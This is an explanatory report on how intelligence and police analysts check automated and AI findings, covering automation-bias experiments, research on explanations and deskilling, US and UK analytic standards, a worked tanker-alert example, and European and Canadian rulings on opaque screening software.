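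A chart for comparing the five features accidentally displayed wrong data, which provided another test. The analysts noticed the error, and having other figures to compare with the chart probably helped. The researchers discarded the results for that chart.

The analysts found LATIS easy to use but disagreed about how useful it was, including whether it made them more productive. In three comments, analysts asked for a way to hide columns in the matrix. Hiding columns would make the matrix easier to read, but a hidden column might contain the behaviour that distinguishes two offenders.

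The study did not measure whether decisions improved. Every list contained a known link, so the researchers could have counted how many analysts found it and compared them with analysts who worked without LATIS. They report neither the count nor the comparison. They had also helped to develop the tool, and two of them sat in the room taking notes, which may have made the analysts more careful. Police analysts who spend an hour or two on one offence work under different conditions from intelligence officers with a queue of alerts. Nobody could check crimes that the software left out of the top 20.

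### Checking work that someone else has done

Gu and colleagues observed 22 data analysts from a large software company whose only task was to check AI-written analyses. In 39 of their 52 checks, the analysis contained an error. A practice example had already shown the analysts that the AI could be wrong, but they noticed a possible problem in only 34 of the 52 checks. In at least five checks of a flawed analysis, therefore, the analyst reached a verdict without noticing anything wrong.

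Analysts used their knowledge of the subject to catch errors that had nothing to do with code. One became suspicious because a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another analyst had never used the programming language the AI used, so they translated each step of its analysis into a language they knew.

But the AI's explanation could also mislead people who looked at the data. One analyst reviewed the original table with the explanation beside it, formed a wrong idea of what the result should be, and approved the AI's wrong answer because it matched. It is probably safer to work out roughly what the answer should look like before reading how the software reached its own.

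Van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Know What You Do Not Know* that intelligence analysts routinely build findings on data that they may not share or even see. If two analysts report to a third, the third can't easily judge how reliable the original sources were. They also describe a "false sense of validation", in which people act on less complete information because they believe that a human is in the loop. For example, a commander may assume that the analyst checked a link between a person and a phone, while the analyst assumes that the reporting officer did.

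The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, consulted people in the field for its study *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority, the study found that how analysts handle machine learning output depends heavily on their working context, and that technical explanations focus too much on mathematics. It recommends different explanations for data scientists, analysts and overseers, and involving analysts in designing and testing the models. It also suggests that agencies offer data science as a support service, which would give analysts who can't read code someone to ask. Consultations are a good way to learn what analysts want, but they can't show whether tailored explanations prevent mistakes.

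Analysts and their customers may gain more from information about uncertainty than from the mathematics. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe software that predicted crime in Washington with high accuracy, but its danger zone covered the whole pedestrian area downtown. Officers planning searches for roadside bombs in Iraq got more use from systems that were right perhaps 30% of the time but reported their uncertainty.

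### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid missed 41% of such events, compared with 3% for students without one. On an intelligence platform, most ships and phones trigger no alert, so errors of omission may be more common than errors of commission, and they are harder to notice.

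Professionals also make errors of commission. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
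| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experienced doctors were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong.

Two experiments with military participants found much less deference to the machine. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they thought was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Such switches made up 3.9%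 of all the cadets' trials with AI advice and 9.0% of the comparison group's.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason but can't prove it. The public took the test three years earlier than the cadets and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, compared with 77% for the cadets. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer.

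The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of trials, is probably too high. It would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions = 524), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start had nothing to change, but they would be counted as rejecting the advice.

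Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

The second and larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. He reports no evidence of automation bias,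 and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison shows that participants trusted the software less than they trusted people, but they could still have approved too many of the strikes recommended by both. Willingness to approve a strike also doesn't show whether someone can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Participants in both experiments also didn't spend weeks working through real recommendations under pressure. Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

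Some people may ignore the software's output rather than follow or resist it, and an access log would not show whether they had. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that recorded participants' decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggest that people may not consider a tool's data at all, although most researchers assume that they do.

Experiments on analysis itself are still small. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool. With 15 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about one standard deviation or more. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test at the US Army's staff college that compared a traditional staff of 14 students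 with two students who used AI agents on a Palantir platform. Because the teams differed in both size and tools, the test can't isolate the AI's effect.

Van Gerwen and colleagues attribute the shortage of evidence partly to established experimental methods in cybersecurity, which assume that inputs are complete, correct and from known sources. Threat intelligence seldom meets any of these conditions.

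### Whether explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study's 1,626 online participants either answered questions from a law school entrance test or judged whether reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

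Clinicians did slightly better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they got 73% of the diagnoses right. Some then saw predictions from a normal model, and others saw predictions from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was old. Half the clinicians also saw a saliency map of the chest X-ray.

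| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with saliency map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with saliency map | −9.1 |

The maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians. But the maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

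Other experiments did reduce acceptance of wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 online participants choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an agency that chooses software by its users' ratings might reject the safer version.

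*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its proposed path. Seeing the path made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in hard mazes, because following the path is much quicker than solving the maze. It made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly themselves. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less, and a larger reward for correct answers made people check more.

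Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory that fits these conflicting results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If the answer is a path drawn through a maze, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the words that made a review seem positive, or a coloured patch on an X-ray, shows what influenced the model, but the person still has to solve the original problem. They add that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which limits what any explanation method can achieve.

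By this standard, "length of gap: 3.3 points" is a weak explanation of the alert about the Orla Star because it doesn't help the analyst check whether the ship loaded oil. A link to satellite images from before and after the gap would help her do that. The crime analysts' behaviour is consistent with this idea. LATIS displayed five coloured features, but the analysts looked most at the number that led them to the case file.

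Fok and Weld's theory is also a reason for caution about the Israeli result. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the system and trust in human officers, and writes in the abstract that explainable features led to more thoughtful evaluation. Closing the gap is an improvement if the extra detail helped participants recognise sound recommendations. If it only made the system seem more competent, they would have approved more bad strikes too. To tell which happened, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did.

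### Losing the skill to check

Checking automated findings depends on skills that analysts acquire by doing the work the software now does. Hepenstal and colleagues describe a program that extracts names and places from reports into a database. It saves the analyst hours of reading. But reading reports is how she learned what is normal in her field, and she needs that knowledge to notice an odd detail, see that something is missing or judge what her customer will find interesting. A new analyst who has only searched the database may never acquire that knowledge.

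This warning is an inference from six interviews. The best measurement of such an effect comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

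An intelligence agency would struggle to notice a similar decline, because it seldom learns what its analysts missed. Fluent drafts may make the decline even harder to detect. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative. This claim, too, has no measurements behind it, but someone who hasn't read the underlying reports could plausibly judge a draft partly by its style.

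Hepenstal and colleagues want automatic extraction to present the data in a way that still lets analysts learn what is normal. An agency could also have each analyst read a random sample of the original reports, which would maintain their knowledge and test the software. If the software processes 200 reports a day and an analyst reads ten of them in full, she reads 50 in a five-day week. If the software misses something important in 2% of reports, she will find about one such miss a week.

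### When checking happens

Access to the source is the best-supported of the conditions that determine whether people check. The crime analysts could go from the ranked list to the full file, and they did so throughout. The maze experiments showed that people check more when checking takes less effort. An analyst whose clearance doesn't cover the informant's report on Anton can't verify his link to the phone, however careful she is. Someone with access has to check it for her and record what they found.

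Skill also helps people check automated findings, but it doesn't guarantee that they catch the errors. Very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions far more often than beginners did, but still accepted many. People who know the subject seem to catch different errors from people who know the software's methods, as with the analyst who recognised *Jurassic World* and the one who translated the code. A team may therefore do better with both kinds of knowledge.

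Studies of working analysts have tested time and workload the least, although these may matter most in practice. The crime analysts worked at their own pace, and Gu and colleagues deliberately avoided time pressure. An analyst with 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. If it takes 25 minutes to open the port register, find a satellite image and compare other ships' signals, she can check 19 alerts properly and has no time for the other 41. If the platform cuts the check to six minutes by showing these records beside the alert, she can check all 60. Written standards prescribe many such checks, but analysts also need enough time to do them.

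Staff cuts have the same effect as a longer queue. If two people with AI agents produce as much as a staff of 14, each has seven times as much to check.

More accurate software can also lead analysts to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. When errors are rare, most checks find nothing. If 95% of a platform's matches are right, an analyst has to check 20 on average to find one mistake. At 25 minutes each, that takes more than a full shift. She may reasonably decide to do other work instead, although the one wrong match could put a stranger's phone on a target list.

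Airport screeners have a similar problem because they almost never see a real bomb. Their machines therefore insert images of weapons into some X-rays of bags and record whether the screeners report them. An agency could plant errors in a training copy of its platform, such as false merges, outdated addresses and references that don't support the text. It could also vary the number of alerts in the queue to measure the effect of workload. If its analysts caught nine out of ten planted errors with 20 alerts a day but only four out of ten with 60, the agency would know that 60 alerts a day was too many.

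## What standards and courts require before a finding is used

Before an agency can test how well its analysts check findings, it has to decide what they should check. American and British intelligence agencies have written professional standards for this, largely in response to failures before the 2003 Iraq war. European courts have added legal limits, and one court ruled out a class of software for screening air passengers, partly because it might be impossible to explain the software's results.

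### The American and British standards

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American and British agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Much of the American evidence for mobile weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In Britain, Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that several key judgements didn't reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them, as Hughes, Carter and colleagues recount in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024).

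The American agencies adopted common standards in 2007. They revised and reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on their public website. The text itself, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is Intelligence Community Directive 203. Four of its nine rules on analytic method matter most for an automated finding:

- Analysts should describe their sources and methods, including how old and complete the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them.
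- They should separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. "Phone 4417 called the number on the port form" is evidence, while "Anton had the phone that night" is an assumption. If the argument depends on an assumption, they should say what follows if it is wrong.
- They should state how likely a judgement is, how confident they are in its basis, and what causes the uncertainty.
- They should assess plausible alternative explanations and name signs that would make each more or less likely.

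ODNI's directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information, so a police force or immigration agency can use the same platform without following the directive.

ODNI's companion directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote should lead to the most original usable version of the information, so an analyst would cite the officer's report about Anton instead of the watch list it was copied into. If a source can change, like a web page, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. A platform that only links to an outside register therefore needs a way to save what the analyst saw.

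Directive 206 covers only the types of finished report that agencies designate, so an alert on a screen needs no endnotes. In a crisis or an urgent military operation, an agency can also send out a report without full sourcing and add the missing sources within 30 days, though a commander may have acted on the report long before then.

Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in response to the Butler review. PHIA's common standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Auditability is the hardest standard for an opaque model to meet, because another person has to be able to retrace how the analyst reached the conclusion.

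### Words for probability

In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had all agreed on the wording, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The United States and Britain now tie such words to numbers.

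| American terms | Range | British terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
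| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between most of its ranges so that analysts don't argue over whether a chance is 22% or 23%. The differences between the two scales could also confuse allies. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more alarming.

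Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how sure the analyst is of that estimate. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who has heard one rumour might put the chance of a coup at 80% but have little confidence in that figure. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers may confuse them.

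### Rules written for AI

The agencies wrote these standards for human analysis, and rules for software came later. Federal News Network reports that ODNI set a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. A broader directive, number 505, followed on 17 January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds people responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's recommendations. Recipients must be told, for example by a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

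The directive also requires agencies to list their models in a central registry and audit them periodically. Agencies must preserve the trail from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", so they could still use a model whose trail nobody can follow. The U.S. Code adds guidelines for testing models, documenting models that agencies buy, and tracking which other systems a retrained model affects.

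Directive 505's rules on risk management and impact assessments rely on NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump replaced in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration says in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that the old document burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write governance rules for AI in national security systems, as Edwards reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). Agencies then have to revise their own policies.

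Directive 505 itself gives analysts the right to reject a finding and readers the right to know about the use of AI, so these rights don't depend on NSM-25, though the new rules could still change them. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that nobody disables or modifies, without prior approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. This would help with explanations by making it harder for a supplier to replace a tested model unnoticed.

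Neither set of rules settles how much an analyst may rely on a model. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) lists questions American agencies still face, including how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to place in it. The opinion piece *Sustaining Decision Advantage* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) argues that the standards date from a time of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and warns that following them can become a show of compliance for the bureaucracy.

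### Checking one alert

An analyst can arrange the directives' requirements as a procedure, although the directives themselves don't. The alert about the Orla Star can serve as an example, assuming the eleven-hour gap in the ship's signal fell on the night of 28 March. The screen rounds its score of 0.87 to 0.9.

1. Trace the alert to its source records. She opens the tracking data and the insurer's file that supplied the change of flag. The insurer spells the ship's name differently, but both records carry the same IMO number, which a ship keeps for life. The match holds.
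2. Date each observation. She has satellite images from 27 and 30 March. An image from after the tanker's port call on 3 April would have been much less useful, because the crew could have loaded cargo there.
3. Test whether the sources are independent. An allied service also reports that the tanker "went dark", but its endnote leads to the same commercial tracking company. She counts the two as one source.
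4. Look for contrary evidence. Nine other ships in the same waters kept their signals, which counts against jamming. A repair yard sent the owner an invoice for a new transmitter on 6 April, which counts against deliberate concealment.
5. Compare rival explanations against all the evidence, as in the table below.
6. State likelihood and confidence separately. She writes: "The Orla Star probably took on sanctioned oil on the night of 28 March. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests mainly on two satellite images."
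7. Record the tool. She notes the scoring program's version, the alert threshold, the inputs and the date of the run. She also mentions in the report that software first drew attention to the ship.

| Evidence | The crew loaded sanctioned oil | The transmitter failed | Someone jammed the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal stopped for eleven hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nine nearby ships kept their signals | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
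| The owner bought a new transmitter | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| The hull was four metres lower afterwards | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The alert that started the inquiry is in the first row. It fits every explanation, so it can't help her choose between them. The satellite images help most, although she still has to ask an imagery specialist whether ballast water could have lowered the hull that much. The explanations can also overlap, since the transmitter may have failed and the captain may have used the opportunity to load.

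### Why a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90%

The score beside the alert depends on how common smugglers were in the program's training data. A reader who sees 0.9 may mistake it for a 90% chance that the tanker carried sanctioned oil, which would be "very likely" on the American scale.

Suppose half the ships in the training data were smugglers, and the program's scores were accurate for those ships. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the ship's features multiplied them by 9. If only one ship in 1,000 at sea is smuggling, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same features raise them to 9 to 999, a chance of about 0.9%. If one in 100 is smuggling, the chance is about 8%.

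An agency can avoid guessing the base rate by looking at what happened after earlier alerts. Suppose investigators followed up 200 ships with scores near 0.9 and found that 30 were carrying sanctioned oil. A new ship with that score then has about a 15% chance of carrying sanctioned oil, with a range of 11% to 21% because of the sample size. This works only if the 200 ships were typical of ships with similar scores. If investigators chose the most suspicious ones, 15% is too high.

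Suppose the rest of the analyst's evidence is ten times as likely if the tanker loaded sanctioned oil as if it didn't. That evidence raises the chance from 15% to 64%, which both countries call "likely". Had she taken the score at face value and started from 90%, the same evidence would have raised the chance to 99%, and she would have written "almost certain".

The score may also measure something different from what she is judging in her report, which is what the crew did on one night. The program measured how closely the Orla Star resembles ships that inspectors caught.

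### How well comparing hypotheses works

The table of evidence and explanations comes from analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with it, and tries to reject hypotheses instead of confirming a favourite. She then checks whether the conclusion would still hold if an important piece of evidence were false. The method should counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

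Experiments give little support to the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or work as they liked on a problem with a known answer. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

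*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts' probability estimates with the correct ones. Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who didn't use it.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction in a test with an intelligence scenario.

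The table may cause some of the trouble. An analyst who counts the entries that don't fit gives a forged invoice the same weight as a clear photograph. She may also count two copies of one report as separate evidence, and the table has no column for how rare smuggling is. The experiments don't establish which of these plausible reasons matter.

Mandel and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the estimates of several analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. For example, if an analyst gives the three explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, the total is 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 46%, 31% and 23%, which an agency can average with the estimates of colleagues who worked separately.

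The table can still be useful as a record, because a supervisor can see that the analyst considered jamming and why she rejected it. But if an agency needs more accurate probabilities, there is better evidence for averaging several independent estimates than for asking one analyst to fill in a table.

### Telling decision-makers that software was involved

After reaching a judgement, the analyst has to decide how much to tell its reader about the software. The Alan Turing Institute studied this question in work commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then presented 16 senior officials with a fictional election security crisis that included invented results from a machine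 learning classifier.

The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more than they usually would other intelligence. They trusted software more to detect an event than to determine its cause. They thought an AI finding could start an investigation but wouldn't by itself justify high-stakes action, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. One official felt unable to make a decision because they knew so little about AI.

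These reactions come from a single exercise in which the officials knew researchers were watching. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. The study excluded tactical and operational decisions, warrant applications and intelligence from allies, so it doesn't show how an officer would treat an alert before boarding the Orla Star.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers. The main report should be understandable to anyone, with details of the model's performance available on request. Officials could also get a short expert briefing before major decisions that depend on AI. A report needn't mention every use of AI. If software only helped confirm a source, a note about it could distract the reader or give the result undue weight. But the reader needs to know when the conclusion depends on the software, because an error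 in it could make the whole assessment invalid.

The study also suggests that analysts reduce a model's many performance figures to two, its accuracy and its past consistency. They would combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the words for probability and confidence. For rare events, this rating could badly mislead. The courier test described earlier was 99.9% accurate, yet fewer than 1% of its alerts were right. A reader would learn more from the share of past alerts that proved correct.

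Hughes and colleagues argue that the common standards also give a reason to use AI in intelligence, because ignoring a tool that finds patterns people would miss may breach the requirement to be comprehensive. They found that Britain had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems in government, and they propose a formal accreditation programme. A system would have to meet requirements for security, robustness and transparency and carry a record of its known biases. Each agency would then use an accredited process to approve it for a particular problem.

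The second approval matters because a model that reads satellite images well in clear weather may be useless in fog. Repeated tests matter too. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as the data changed.

Britain doesn't appear to have announced such a programme for intelligence analysis since the study. In November 2024 the defence ministry issued rules on dependable AI, which cover defence intelligence but not MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. The closest public equivalent is the scheme that the NGA, the American imagery agency, uses to accredit its models.

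### The EU ruling on passenger data

Professional standards let an analyst use an opaque model's output as a lead if she finds other evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' names, itineraries, payment details and other booking data to a national police unit. The unit's software compares the data with watch lists and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

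The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The directive requires officials to set criteria in advance, so the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change those criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Officials then could not properly review the match, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

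The judges also had figures on errors from 2018 and 2019, when individual reviews rejected the automated matches of at least five out of every six people identified. These figures are a strong argument for having the reviews, but they don't show that the remaining people had done anything wrong, only that a reviewer let their matches stand.

A person must therefore examine every match before the police unit passes it on. States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the unit must document the review. The screening criteria must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against them. Authorities can't base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone. If the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where this would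 threaten state security.

The ruling leaves some doubt about models that learn once and then stay fixed. Suppose a police unit trains a random forest on past cases, has officials approve it and never lets it update itself. The model doesn't change its own criteria, so it may fall outside the ban's wording. But if nobody can tell why it flagged a passenger, the court's objection to opacity still applies. A short scorecard whose points officials have chosen would satisfy both the ban and the objection.

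### The German ruling on police data

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that two state laws on automated police data analysis, in Hesse and Hamburg, were unconstitutional. Hesse's police were already using hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham, while Hamburg had no such platform in operation. The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse's remain in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

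The police had argued that they already held the data lawfully. The court replied that combining and analysing data can be a new intrusion, because it can reveal things about a person that no single file contained. Police files also cover witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime, and a link in the software could bring any of them under suspicion.

The court then made the legal threshold depend on which data the police analyse and what the software does with them. Searching a few files for exact matches is a mild intrusion, while combining large amounts of data on uninvolved people to produce profiles or predictions is a severe one. The police may use the severe kind of analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Both laws had allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent crimes without requiring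 such a danger.

The judges were also concerned that software that learns could move away from what its programmers intended, and that its errors could become hard to trace. They said its use calls for special safeguards but didn't ban it outright, so their ruling is less strict on this point than the EU court's. But the ruling covers more of an analyst's work, because it treats joining databases as an intrusion even when every result is easy to explain.

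German states have kept passing such laws. Hesse rewrote its law in 2023, and Bavaria gave its police a legal basis for a Palantir system in 2024. Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025, months after its police signed a contract with Palantir. The Society for Civil Rights, the group behind the 2023 case, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025.

### National security and outside oversight

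The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many police uses of AI. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must design them so that people can oversee their use and remain aware of automation bias. The act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. But if an agency lends such a system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the act applies to that use.

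The same platform could therefore have to meet these duties when the police use it but be exempt when an intelligence service does. The service must still comply with its country's constitution and human rights law, but because of the exclusion, outsiders often depend on a specialised oversight body to find out how the software works.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which inspects the country's security services, examined how the border agency picks out air passengers for closer checks. Officers and software use combinations of indicators from passenger data, such as travel patterns, to identify possible security threats or smugglers before they land. The review agency found that the border agency hadn't consistently shown an adequate justification for using these indicators. The border agency also hadn't documented its choices well enough for anyone to verify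 that they were all lawful. The reviewers warned that the selection could be discriminatory without a demonstrated connection between an indicator and a threat. They recommended that the border agency base each indicator on information that justifies its use and keep that justification up to date.
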